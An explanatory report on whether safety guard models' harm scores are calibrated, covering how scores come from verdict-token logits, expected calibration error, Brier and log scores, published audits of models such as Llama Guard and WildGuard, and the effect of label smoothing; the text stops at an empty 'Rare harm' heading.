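# Can softened training labels make safety classifiers calibrated?

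## What does it mean for a safety classifier to be calibrated?

A guard model is a classifier that predicts whether text breaks a safety policy. Most are language models fine-tuned for the job. A company that runs a chatbot can use one to check the user's message (prompt classification), the chatbot's reply (response classification), or both. Along with its verdict, the guard model outputs a harm score between 0 and 1, which is the probability it gives to the verdict "harmful". Operators use this score to decide what to block, allow or send to a human reviewer.

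A safety classifier is calibrated if its scores match how often the texts with those scores are harmful. For example, nine in ten of the texts it scores at 0.9 should be harmful. If only six in ten are, an operator who sets a threshold of 0.9 and trusts the score will block far more harmless text than intended. One proposed fix is to soften the training labels, so that the classifier learns from a target such as "95% harmful" instead of "harmful". The alternative is to leave training unchanged and rescale the finished model's scores.

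### How a harm score comes out of a language model

*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes a design from Meta that is still typical. The input has four parts: numbered categories of violation with a description of each, an instruction to judge either the user or the chatbot, the conversation, and the required format of the answer. The output starts with "safe" or "unsafe". If the conversation is judged unsafe, a second line lists the categories violated.

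A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and before each one it computes a raw number, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Only two of these matter for the harm score. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, take the logits of the two verdict tokens and renormalise over them, so that the two probabilities add up to 1:

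$$p(\text{harmful}) = \frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}} + e^{z_{\text{safe}}}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-g}}, \qquad g = z_{\text{unsafe}} - z_{\text{safe}}$$

The difference *g*, called the logit gap, fully determines the harm score. A gap of 0 gives 0.5, a gap of 2 gives 0.88, and a gap of 5 gives 0.993. A gap of −2 gives 0.12, so the verdict is "safe" and the classifier's confidence, meaning the probability of the verdict it chose, is 0.88. Renormalising discards the probability the model put on other words, which is usually small. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025), an Apple study of safety classification and hallucination detection, found that the two label probabilities typically summed to nearly 1 before renormalising.

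Other classifiers compute the score differently. Google's *ShieldGemma* (2024) checks whether a text violates one stated principle by comparing the log-likelihoods of the tokens "Yes" and "No". Its formula also includes a temperature that divides the log-likelihoods and a constant that pulls the score towards 0.5. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) replaces the verdict tokens with a small two-output layer on top of a text encoder. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) compares how probable the text itself is under the labels "unsafe" and "safe", and uses the difference between the two log-likelihoods instead of the logit gap.

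In the designs with verdict tokens, the score depends on the model's instructions as well as the model itself. Weng, Li and Martin (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, gave seven general models that accept images and text the same safety question in 15 wordings, with the task and labels unchanged. The harm score of a single input varied across the wordings with an average standard deviation of 0.16 to 0.30. None of these models had been fine-tuned as guards, and the scores of a guard model that always sees its training template may well vary less.

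A model can also be asked to state its confidence, for example as "85% confident". That figure is generated text, and no formula ties it to the logit gap. Chegini and colleagues compared the two kinds of score on safety benchmarks, using the reasoning model QwQ-32B and a threshold that flagged at most 1% of harmless texts. Without reasoning, the token score caught 30.6% of the harmful texts and the stated confidence caught 10.0%. With reasoning before the verdict, the figures were 16.8% and 15.5%. They partly attribute the weakness of stated confidence to its few distinct values, which leave little room to tune a threshold.

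Whether a model's stated confidence or its token probability is better calibrated can depend on the text that precedes the answer when the token probability is measured. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) tested five open models on four question-answering datasets, changing only that text while holding each answer and its stated confidence fixed. The average token confidence went from 0.149 to 0.732, and the better calibrated score switched in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset.

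### Calibration and the expected calibration error

The usual definition of calibration comes with an example from Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*: of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8 each, 80 should be correct. In symbols, with $\hat{y}$ for the verdict, $y$ for the true label and $\hat{p}$ for the confidence,

$$P(\hat{y} = y \mid \hat{p} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p.$$

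Calibration is therefore a property of a set of predictions, since a single right or wrong verdict can't refute a predicted probability of 0.8. The definition also assumes a true label. For a safety classifier, that may be the verdict of a written policy or the share of annotators who would call the text harmful, and the two can differ.

No finite test set has enough cases at every value of *p*. Researchers therefore sort the predictions into bins of similar confidence and compare average confidence with accuracy in each. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of items in the bin:

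$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of items in bin *m*, and *n* is the total number of items. Suppose a guard model judges 100 prompts, and we use three bins to keep the arithmetic simple. Published figures mostly use ten or more bins of equal width.

| Confidence | Items | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of items |
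|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.7 | 20 | 0.60 | 11 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 0.7–0.9 | 30 | 0.80 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 50 | 0.98 | 44 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.09, or 9%. Liu and colleagues call an ECE above 10% poor calibration, and each released guard model they tested averaged above that. The classifier in the table is overconfident throughout. In the top bin, an operator would expect one error in 50 verdicts but get six.

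ECE ignores the sign of the gap, so a classifier that was underconfident by the same amounts would also score 0.09. Errors within a bin can also cancel out. Suppose a bin holds 20 verdicts at confidence 0.8, ten "harmful" and ten "safe". If six of the "harmful" verdicts and all ten "safe" ones are right, accuracy is 16 out of 20 and the gap is zero, yet four of the ten messages the guard model blocked were harmless. For an operator who thresholds the harm score, binning by harm score is more informative than binning by confidence.

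A worse problem is that a classifier can have an ECE of zero without catching any harmful prompts. Suppose 10 prompts in 100 are harmful, and a classifier ignores its input and gives every prompt a harm score of 0.10. It labels every prompt safe with confidence 0.90 and is right 90 times out of 100, so its confidence matches its accuracy and its ECE is exactly zero.

Weng and colleagues ran this check on real data. Their constant score was 0.403, the share of unsafe items in their training set. A constant's ECE is its distance from the share of unsafe items in the test set, which was 0.381 on one benchmark and 0.430 on the other, so the constant's ECE was about 0.02 and 0.03. The seven models, each with its score averaged over the 15 wordings, had an ECE of 0.109 and 0.163. The constant had a much lower ECE than the models, but it cannot rank unsafe items above safe ones better than chance,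 while the models placed a random unsafe item above a random safe one about 73% of the time.

### Scores that reward honest probabilities

Two other measures use each item's outcome. The Brier score is the squared difference between the harm score and the outcome (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless), averaged over items. The log score, also known as log loss or negative log-likelihood, is minus the logarithm of the probability the classifier gave to the actual outcome. Lower is better for both. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in the lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, classes both as proper scoring rules, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating the true probability.

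For the Brier score this takes one line to check. Let *q* be the true chance that a prompt is harmful and *p* the harm score. The expected penalty is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The classifier cannot change the term *q*(1 − *q*), and the other term is zero only when *p* = *q*. For the log score, setting the derivative of −*q* ln *p* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*) to zero also gives *p* = *q*. Suppose 70% of prompts of a certain kind are harmful. A classifier that gives them 0.7 has an expected Brier score of 0.21 and an expected log score of 0.61. Exaggerating to 0.95 worsens these to 0.27 and 0.93, and hedging at 0.5 worsens them to 0.25 and 0.69. Accuracy, by contrast, is the same for 0.51, 0.7 and 0.95, since all three produce the verdict "harmful". Valdenegro-Toro gives accuracy as an example of a measure that is not proper.

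The Brier and log scores differ in how heavily they penalize confident errors. An error at confidence 0.99 receives a penalty of 0.98 under the Brier score and 4.6 under the log score. At 0.9999, the Brier penalty is barely higher, since it cannot exceed 1, but the log penalty doubles to 9.2. A few errors made with near-certainty can therefore dominate a log score.

Both measures penalize the constant classifier for failing to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. If 10 of 100 prompts are harmful, a constant 0.10 has an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.09. A classifier that gives 0.8 to ten prompts, eight of them harmful, and 0.022 to the other ninety, two of them harmful, also has an ECE of nearly zero, but its Brier score is 0.036. However, Brier and log scores combine calibration with the ability to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, so a classifier can improve its score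 by separating them better even while its calibration gets worse. For this reason, it is useful to report ECE as well.

The model does not always beat a constant guess on proper scores either. On the benchmark that supplied the training prevalence, the averaged models of Weng and colleagues beat the constant guess by 6.2% on log loss, but on the other benchmark they were 8.5% worse. They could still distinguish unsafe from safe to some degree on that second benchmark, but their probabilities were so overstated that the constant guess had a lower log loss.

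### Accuracy, calibration and ranking

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that are right. If a guard model judges 100 prompts, gets 90 right and gives every verdict a confidence of 0.99, it is fairly accurate but badly calibrated.

A classifier can be calibrated without being accurate. One that gets 60 of the 100 right and assigns a confidence of 0.60 every time is perfectly calibrated, but few operators would want it.

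A classifier ranks its verdicts well when its errors get lower confidence than its correct verdicts. Ranking is the property that matters for selective classification, where the system decides the confident cases by itself and passes the rest to a person. Suppose a classifier gives 90 correct verdicts a confidence of 0.99 and ten wrong ones a confidence of 0.97. A reviewer who takes the ten least confident cases finds every error, so the ranking is perfect, but the calibration is very poor because every verdict at 0.97 was wrong.

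The common measure of ranking is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Kim and Kang use it to measure the probability that a correct answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one. Weng and colleagues use it to measure the probability that an unsafe item gets a higher harm score than a safe one. Chance-level ranking scores 0.5 in both cases, but the two AUROCs measure different things and are not interchangeable. Dividing every logit gap by the same positive number changes the confidences but leaves both orderings the same, so this kind of rescaling cannot fix errors in ranking.

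A safety classifier can improve on one of these properties while getting worse on another. Chegini and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to judge prompts and responses, and ran it with and without written reasoning before the verdict. Reasoning raised accuracy, but at a threshold that allowed 1% false alarms, it cut the share of harmful texts caught from 40.0% to 13.8%. It had pushed scores to the extremes for wrong verdicts as well as right ones. In one example, from a Llama model without fine-tuning, the harm score of a harmless prompt rose from 9% to 99% during the reasoning. The loss was limited to strict thresholds, but over all thresholds together, reasoning generally improved how well the scores ranked harmful texts above harmless ones.

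### Hard labels, soft labels and overconfidence

A hard label puts all the probability on one class, such as 1 on "harmful" and 0 on "harmless". A soft label splits the probability between the classes, such as 0.8 and 0.2. The split can come from a fixed rule, from annotators or from other models.

One way to soften labels is a fixed rule called label smoothing, which *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015) proposed for image classifiers. It takes a share ε of the probability from the labelled class and spreads it evenly over all classes, including the labelled one. With two classes and ε = 0.1, every "harmful" label becomes 0.95 for harmful and 0.05 for the other class, whatever the prompt. A developer can instead keep the annotators' votes and use them as soft labels, so that two "harmful" votes out of three become 0.67. A developer can also ask one or more other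 models for a probability and train the guard model to match it.

Cross-entropy, the standard training loss, works with hard or soft labels, but guard models have mostly been trained on hard ones. *ShieldGemma* sent each item to three raters and kept the majority vote, so a two-to-one split produced the same label as a unanimous verdict. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), which judges a response token by token, trains on labels of 0 and 1 and leaves contested responses out of the loss, even though soft labels would have differed most from hard ones on those responses.

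On a hard label, cross-entropy is the log score, which is best on average over fresh cases when a classifier reports the true probabilities. Training on it can still make a classifier overconfident, because training minimises the loss on a fixed sample. Suppose annotators would call a certain borderline prompt harmful seven times in ten. If the training set contained that prompt ten times, with seven "harmful" labels, a prediction of 0.7 would minimise the loss on it. Normally the prompt occurs once, with one label. If that label is "harmful", a model large enough to distinguish the prompt from all the others minimises its loss by moving its prediction to 1.

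With a hard label, the cross-entropy loss shrinks as the logit gap *m* in favour of that label grows, but it never reaches zero. The loss is ln(1 + e^−*m*), which is 0.127 at *m* = 2, 0.0067 at *m* = 5 and 0.000045 at *m* = 10. The gradient on each logit is the predicted probability minus the target probability. For the labelled class this is *p* − 1, where *p* is the predicted probability of that class, and it is negative at any finite gap. Once the model gets every training item right, doubling all the gaps lowers every loss without changing any verdict. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) gives the general result that when a classifier can separate the training data perfectly, no finite weights minimise cross-entropy, and driving it towards zero takes weights that grow without limit.

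Guo and colleagues found that late in the training of a 110-layer image network, its predicted probabilities got worse as its accuracy improved. Log loss on test images rose while test error fell from 29% to 27%. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, proved a version of this for logistic regression with noisy labels and more parameters than examples. If training stops at the right time, the model's probabilities approach the true ones as the sample grows. If training continues to convergence, a calibration error remains and the expected log loss is unbounded. The theorem gives no practical stopping rule, because the right stopping time depends on the true parameters, which are unknown in practice.

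It is less certain how far the argument applies to guard models. Inan and colleagues trained Llama Guard for 500 steps, about one pass through the data, which is far from convergence. Some of the overconfidence may instead come from the underlying language model. In *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025) found that general language models became visibly overconfident on a multiple-choice knowledge test after instruction tuning, the stage that teaches them to follow requests. They connect this to a loss of diversity in the models' internal features. *ShieldGemma* starts from instruction-tuned models, so it could already have been overconfident before safety training began.

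Softening looked promising because it stops the loss from rewarding ever-wider logit gaps. With a target of 0.95, the gradient is *p* − 0.95, which reaches zero at a gap of ln(0.95/0.05), about 2.9. Widening the gap further raises the loss. *Bag of Tricks for Image Classification with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) compared two image networks, one trained with smoothing and one without, and found that the smoothed network's gaps centred on the theoretical value, with fewer extremes. A fixed smoothing rule sets the same value for a blatant request and a borderline one. Annotator votes set a separate value for each item, so two votes out of three correspond to a gap of ln 2, about 0.7. However, three votes out of three produce a hard label again, and the gap for that item has no limit.

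## How far can the confidence of released guard models be trusted?

Most released guard models are overconfident in their verdicts, but the size of the error depends heavily on the test data. Liu and colleagues ran the first broad audit in 2024, covering nine open guard models and 12 public datasets, with verdicts grouped into 15 bins by confidence. Six of the models check both prompts and responses: three generations of Meta's Llama Guard, two versions of NVIDIA's Aegis Guard, and WildGuard from the Allen Institute for AI. The other three check only responses: MD-Judge, from the Shanghai AI Lab, and two classifiers from HarmBench, a benchmark of attacks on chatbots. The figures describe an earlier generation of guard models, since Meta has now released Llama Guard 4 and newer families such as Alibaba's Qwen3Guard are available.

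The table gives each model's average ECE in percent. The middle column recomputes the prompt average without two datasets that contain only harmful prompts.

| Guard model | Prompts | Prompts, mixed datasets only | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 28.5 | 19.7 | 22.7 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 22.9 | 20.7 | 23.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1 | 19.2 | 24.0 |
| Aegis Guard, defensive | 22.7 | 19.7 | 26.1 |
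| Aegis Guard, permissive | 22.0 | 15.5 | 19.4 |
| WildGuard | 14.4 | 18.1 | 18.8 |
| HarmBench-Llama | – | – | 28.0 |
| HarmBench-Mistral | – | – | 17.8 |
| MD-Judge | – | – | 11.4 |

Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard had confidence above 90% in most of their verdicts on prompts from WildGuardMix, a dataset of synthetic and real conversations. Liu and colleagues classify these three models, Llama Guard 2 and both HarmBench classifiers as overconfident, but not the Aegis models or MD-Judge. The defensive Aegis model still had an expected calibration error of 29.3% on WildGuardMix responses, which suggests that its confidence was often too low.

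A model's average ECE also hides large differences between datasets. WildGuard had an ECE of 5.0% on XSTest, which mixes unsafe prompts with safe ones that sound dangerous, and 33.8% on a moderation dataset from OpenAI. The first Llama Guard had an ECE of 9.0% on the OpenAI data but 68.1% on HarmBench's prompts.

All 239 prompts in HarmBench and all 100 in the SimpleSafetyTests dataset are harmful, which changes what ECE measures. If a classifier gives a harmful prompt a harm score of *p* and its verdict is "harmful", it is right with confidence *p*, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is 1 − *p*. If its verdict is "safe", it is wrong with confidence 1 − *p*, and the gap is again 1 − *p*. Apart from gaps that cancel within a bin, the ECE is therefore one minus the average harm score, and it is zero only if the classifier scores every prompt at 1. For example, a classifier that gives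 0.8 to a kind of prompt that is harmful eight times in ten is perfectly calibrated on those prompts, but its ECE is 0.2 on a dataset that keeps only the harmful ones.

The first Llama Guard shows this effect. It missed 13% of SimpleSafetyTests, but its ECE on that dataset was 32.6%. The misses can account for at most 13 of those points, so the rest must come from correct verdicts given with too little confidence. Without the two harmful-only datasets, the six models' average ECEs range from 15.5% to 20.7% rather than from 14.4% to 28.5%, and the permissive Aegis model replaces WildGuard as the model with the lowest average. All six averages are still above the 10% that Liu and colleagues treat as poor.

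### Confident misses and confident false alarms

The Llama Guard models missed harmful texts at a higher rate than they flagged harmless ones on every dataset that contained both, with one exception. On HarmBench responses, Llama Guard 3 flagged 35.3% of the harmless ones and missed only 3.7% of the harmful ones. On WildGuardMix, it missed 34.9% of the 754 harmful prompts and flagged 4.4% of the 971 harmless ones, so about 22% of its "safe" verdicts and 8% of its "unsafe" verdicts were wrong. Most of its verdicts there had a confidence above 90%, so a confident "safe" from this model deserves more doubt than a confident "unsafe".

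*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) measured both calibration and the direction of errors. It drew 198 to 200 items from each of seven safety benchmarks, about half of them harmful. Hu asked every general model the same question, whether to flag the text, and recorded both the token probability of the answer and a confidence from 1 to 10 that the model wrote out. The main subjects were six general open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Four guard models judged the same items in their own formats.

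According to Hu, the general models averaged 94% confidence and 74% accuracy. The 94% appears to be the token probability, because the 20-point gap matches the average ECE of the token scores. The written scores had an average ECE of about 11%.

Two of the models erred in opposite directions. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless items and missed 8% of the harmful ones, with an ECE of 0.73 on harmless items and 0.03 on harmful ones. OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% of the harmless items and missed 54% of the harmful ones, with an ECE of 0.06 on harmless items and 0.31 on harmful ones. As with a harmful-only dataset, each of these ECEs covers only one class. Llama-3.1-8B's 0.03 shows that it gave harmful items scores near 1, as a model that flags nearly everything will, but not that an operator can trust its "harmful" verdicts.

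The figures for each class show how much a balanced test set can mislead. When half the items were harmful, Llama-3.1-8B had an overall ECE of 0.37 and OLMo-2-7B had 0.13, the lowest among the models Hu ranks. If only 5% were harmful and the models treated each class as before, Llama-3.1-8B's ECE would rise to nearly 0.7 and OLMo-2-7B's would fall below 0.08. OLMo-2-7B would then look well calibrated while still missing more than half of the harmful content.

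Written confidence was better calibrated than token probability for all six general models. OLMo-2-7B's ECE, for example, was 0.040 with written confidence and 0.127 with token probability. But token probability separated right verdicts from wrong ones better in all six, which fits Chegini and colleagues' finding that written confidence caught fewer harmful texts at a strict threshold. Token probability is therefore the better choice for an operator who wants to send doubtful cases to a reviewer, despite its higher ECE.

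The guard models did better than the general models on average, mainly because they raised fewer false alarms. The figures below are percentages averaged over six of the seven benchmarks. Hu left out the one on everyday moral judgements, which content-safety guards do not cover.

| Model | False alarms | Misses | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six general models, average | 32.9 | 18.2 | 20.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.8 | 34.5 | 15.5 |
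| WildGuard 7B | 13.1 | 10.9 | 9.2 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 3.8 | 50.2 | 17.8 |
| Aegis 7B | 18.7 | 16.7 | 7.6 |

WildGuard and Aegis had an advantage because the training data of each overlapped with one of the benchmarks. Excluding those two model-benchmark pairs, Hu reports an average ECE of 13% for the guards. ShieldGemma had a disadvantage because its policy covers only four types of harm, and many of the items it missed fall outside them.

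### Moderate calibration error with extreme mistakes

*Safety Reconstructed* extends the evidence to newer models. It compares 12 released guard models with its own, LLaDA-Guard, on seven datasets held out of LLaDA-Guard's training. The table shows ten of the 13 models.

| Guard model | ECE (%) | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 8.8 | 0.085 | 0.33 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 9.5 | 0.098 | 0.47 |
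| WildGuard 7B | 10.9 | 0.104 | 0.48 |
| Granite Guardian 5B | 11.8 | 0.108 | 0.35 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 11.9 | 0.119 | 0.40 |
| NemoGuard 8B | 12.6 | 0.104 | 0.50 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 12.7 | 0.127 | 1.69 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 13.8 | 0.113 | 0.48 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 19.8 | 0.183 | 0.64 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 25.8 | 0.207 | 0.63 |

Llama Guard 4 has an unremarkable ECE, but its log loss is more than twice that of any other model. A classifier that always answered 0.5 would have a log loss of 0.69, so by this measure Llama Guard 4's probabilities are much worse than no information. However, its Brier score, where lower is better, is about half the 0.25 that the same constant classifier would get.

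Extremely confident errors explain how Llama Guard 4 can have a log loss of 1.69 when its ECE and Brier score are both roughly 0.125. A classifier that is almost certain of every verdict and wrong about one time in eight will have an ECE and a Brier score close to 0.125, but its log loss keeps growing with the confidence of its errors. For the log loss to average 1.69, the wrong verdicts need an average penalty of about 13, which means a logit gap of 13 in the wrong direction and a probability of about two in a million for the true label. The errors need not all be equally confident. If 4% of the items had a gap of 30 in the wrong direction, they alone would add 1.2 to the average, which is the whole difference in log loss between Llama Guard 4 and NemoGuard.

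This matters to an operator who multiplies the score by the severity of a harmful reply, or combines it with other evidence, because a score of 0.000002 can outweigh almost anything else in the calculation. An operator who simply blocks everything above 0.5 would not notice.

LLaDA-Guard is unusual in computing its scores with a fine-tuned masked diffusion language model, which learns to fill in hidden words from the text on both sides. To judge a prompt, the system shows the model the label "unsafe", hides a random 15% of the prompt's tokens, and records the log-probability that the model gives to the hidden tokens. It scales this up to the length of the whole prompt and averages over three random choices of hidden tokens. It repeats this with the label "safe", then uses Bayes' rule to turn the difference between the two averages into a harm score, assuming that harmful and harmless texts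 are equally common. To judge a response, the system hides only tokens of the response and leaves the prompt visible.

LLaDA-Guard got the lowest ECE in the comparison even though it was trained on hard labels. Its loss applies cross-entropy to the difference between the two averages and adds a term for reconstructing the text under its true label. *Safety Reconstructed* attributes the low ECE to the need to account for every word, which stops the model from relying on one suspicious phrase. In a test that revealed XSTest prompts 10% at a time, other guard models' scores often jumped to near-certainty at a single fragment, while LLaDA-Guard's rose more gradually. However, the paper does not isolate how accounting for every word affects calibration. It also tests LLaDA-Guard with an ordinary verdict token, but reports only ranking and accuracy for that version.

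The lead is also smaller than it appears in the table. One of the seven datasets, PHTest, contains only harmless prompts that look harmful, so ECE on it mostly reflects a model's false alarm rate. Granite Guardian 2B flagged 72% of them and had an ECE of 65%. Without PHTest, average ECE is 7.7% for LLaDA-Guard, 8.8% for WildGuard and 8.9% for the larger Granite Guardian, and Llama Guard 3 drops from second place to fifth.

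Guard models make some confident errors on responses because their verdicts depend partly on the prompt. Both audits that tested for this dependence found it. Liu and colleagues replaced responses with a single space, which cannot be harmful. Llama Guard 3 gave "safe" an average probability of 63% when the prompt was harmless and 16% when it was harmful. *Safety Reconstructed* paired 250 safe responses first with a harmless prompt and then with a harmful one. The switch raised the share of "unsafe" verdicts by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard, 31 for WildGuard, 13 for Llama Guard 4 and 6 for LLaDA-Guard. The share barely changed for ShieldGemma and NemoGuard, which use a separate template for responses. A chatbot's refusal of a harmful request is also a safe response to a harmful prompt, so some guard models may confidently block refusals.

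### Why figures for the same model disagree

Two audits can report very different calibration errors for the same model on the same dataset. Liu and colleagues measured an ECE of 33.8% for WildGuard on the OpenAI moderation data, while *Safety Reconstructed* reports 20.6%. The figures are 19.8% and 8.0% on ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, and 23.2% and 12.7% on BeaverTails, a set of chatbot responses. Llama Guard 3 shows the same pattern, with 14.5% and 7.7% on ToxicChat. *Safety Reconstructed* does not discuss these differences. Data preparation may explain some of them, since Liu and colleagues shortened long inputs and sampled 2,000 of the 33,400 BeaverTails items, but that hardly seems enough to halve an ECE. It is therefore safer to compare guard models within one audit than across two.

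Chance makes classifiers look less calibrated on small test sets than they are. Suppose a classifier is perfectly calibrated and a bin holds 20 verdicts at confidence 0.8. On average, 16 will be correct, but the number varies by chance, and the bin's accuracy will typically differ from 0.8 by about 7 percentage points. ECE counts this difference as calibration error. With 2,000 verdicts in the bin, the average difference is only 0.7 points. This affects guard models less than other classifiers because most of their verdicts fall in the top bin, but their middle bins can be nearly empty.

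For this reason, Hu pools all seven benchmarks before computing a general model's main ECE. But when benchmarks are pooled, errors in opposite directions can cancel. OLMo-2-7B has a pooled ECE of 12.7%, while its ECEs on the seven separate benchmarks average 17.2% and range from 3.9% to 44.6%.

Few audits report the uncertainty of a guard model's ECE. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026) does, giving Qwen3Guard an ECE of 8.5% on WildGuardMix, with a 95% interval from 6.8% to 10.6%. OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna had an ECE of 10.3% on the same data, with an interval from 8.4% to 12.5%. The intervals overlap, so it is uncertain which model is better calibrated. The 8.5% is not directly comparable with the 13.8% that *Safety Reconstructed* gives for Qwen3Guard 8B, because the 13.8% is an average over datasets on which the model's ECE ranged from 3.2% to 26.9%.

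Guard models also apply their developers' policies, which differ from the ones behind benchmark labels. Liu and colleagues left out ShieldGemma because it checks one policy at a time and the public datasets use different ones. The two later audits included it. In *Safety Reconstructed*, ShieldGemma 2B ranked harmful responses from the SafeRLHF dataset above harmless ones quite well, but it caught only about 15% of the harmful responses at the usual threshold of 0.5. Its harm scores were too low throughout, as one would expect if much of the content fell outside its policy. This problem is different from overconfidence, and dividing the logit gaps by a temperature cannot fix it, because scores below 0.5 stay below 0.5.

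Even under a single policy, some labels are doubtful. Hu had two AI models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, relabel 150 items, and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Over all items, the two models' kappas with the benchmark labels were 0.89 and 0.87. On the 25 items from the Aegis dataset, they were only 0.68 and 0.61, although the models' kappa with each other was 0.91. If the disputed labels are wrong, a guard model's confident, correct answers count as errors, which makes its measured ECE too high.

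### Calibration figures from developers in 2026

Liu and colleagues urged developers to publish calibration results with each new guard model. Some of the papers that introduced guard models in 2026 do, including *Safety Reconstructed* and *ExpGuard*. *ExpGuard* presents a guard model for financial, medical and legal text and reports ECE for it and for several older models. On public prompt datasets, it gives the permissive Aegis model an average ECE of 9.0%, compared with the 22.0% that Liu and colleagues found on a different selection. The Aegis model's ECE was 6.8% on *ExpGuard*'s own specialist prompts, so a guard model can evidently be better calibrated on an unfamiliar subject than on some standard benchmarks.

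*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) also studies calibration, using ResponseGuard, a model that judges text and images without writing out any reasoning. ResponseGuard compares the input with a few learned examples of "safe" and "harmful", and keeps the logit gap between −10 and 10. The log penalty for one error therefore cannot go much above 10, which is less than the average penalty that Llama Guard 4's errors would need in the calculation above. ResponseGuard also blends the learned examples smoothly instead of using only the closest one, so the score can take intermediate values. Na did not test whether the model's calibration depends on this.

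The model in *ProbGuard* (2026) instead estimates the risk of a response while the chatbot is still writing it, using the probabilities the chatbot gives to the response's first words. Over nine combinations of chatbot and dataset, its average ECE was 71.9% lower than that of the best alternative. This reduction is relative, so it would lower an ECE of 20% to 5.6%, but one of 40% only to 11.2%, which is still poor by the 10% standard.

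## What does label smoothing do to a safety classifier's probabilities?

Smoothing of 0.1 sets the target at 0.95 for "harmful" labels and 0.05 for "harmless" ones, and a little algebra shows what a classifier learns from these targets. Take all prompts of a certain kind, and let *q* be the true probability that such a prompt is harmful. Their average target is

$$0.95\,q + 0.05\,(1-q) = 0.05 + 0.9\,q.$$

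Cross-entropy is linear in the target, so the average loss on these prompts equals the loss on their average target, and the harm score that minimises it is that average. For any amount of smoothing ε, a classifier that fits the smoothed labels perfectly has the harm score

$$p = (1-\varepsilon)\,q + \frac{\varepsilon}{2}.$$

Only a true probability of 0.5 comes out unchanged, as the table shows for ε = 0.1.

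| True probability of harm | True logit gap | Harm score after smoothing | Logit gap after smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | −6.91 | 0.051 | −2.93 |
| 0.10 | −2.20 | 0.140 | −1.82 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.860 | 1.82 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.941 | 2.77 |
| 1 | no limit | 0.950 | 2.94 |

Verdicts at a threshold of 0.5 stay the same, but other thresholds change their meaning. An operator who wants to block prompts with at least a 90% chance of harm should set the threshold at 0.86, and a threshold of 0.96 would block nothing. The operator can also recover the true probability with the inverse formula:

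$$q = \frac{p - \varepsilon/2}{1-\varepsilon} = \frac{p-0.05}{0.9}.$$

The formula works only if the classifier has fitted the smoothed labels. A real network can give a new prompt a score of 0.97, which the formula would turn into an impossible probability of 1.02.

*Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for linear classifiers trained with squared loss. With labels of −1 and +1, smoothing of 0.1 multiplies the fitted weights by 0.9, which shrinks every output without changing any verdict.

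### When built-in underconfidence helps

A classifier that perfectly fits smoothed labels is underconfident. If its verdict is right with probability *c*, its confidence is too low by ε(*c* − 0.5), where ε is the amount of smoothing. Averaging over all verdicts gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of ε(accuracy − 0.5). At 90% accuracy and ε = 0.1, the ECE is 4%, whereas a perfect fit to hard labels would give zero.

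Smoothing can therefore improve calibration only by offsetting overconfidence from another cause, chiefly overfitting. Suppose a guard model has memorised its training labels, is just as certain about new prompts, and gets 90% of them right. With hard labels, its confidence is close to 1 and its ECE is 10%. Smoothing of 0.1 lowers its confidence to 0.95 and its ECE to 5%, and smoothing of 0.2 would lower the ECE to zero. If the same model got 98% right, hard labels would give an ECE of 2% and smoothing of 0.1 would raise it to 3%. The best amount of smoothing in this example is twice the error rate on new prompts, which a developer does not know in advance.

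Smoothing is more clearly useful against mistakes made with extreme confidence. An error at confidence 0.95 has a log penalty of 3.0, while Llama Guard 4's errors have an average penalty of about 13. A classifier that is always 0.95 confident and is wrong one time in eight has a log loss of 0.42.

Developers should check which definition of ε their software uses. Valdenegro-Toro defines ε as the probability moved to the wrong classes and gives 0.1 as a typical value. With two verdicts, that makes the targets 0.9 and 0.1, twice as much softening as the same ε produces under the definition used here.

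### Rare harm

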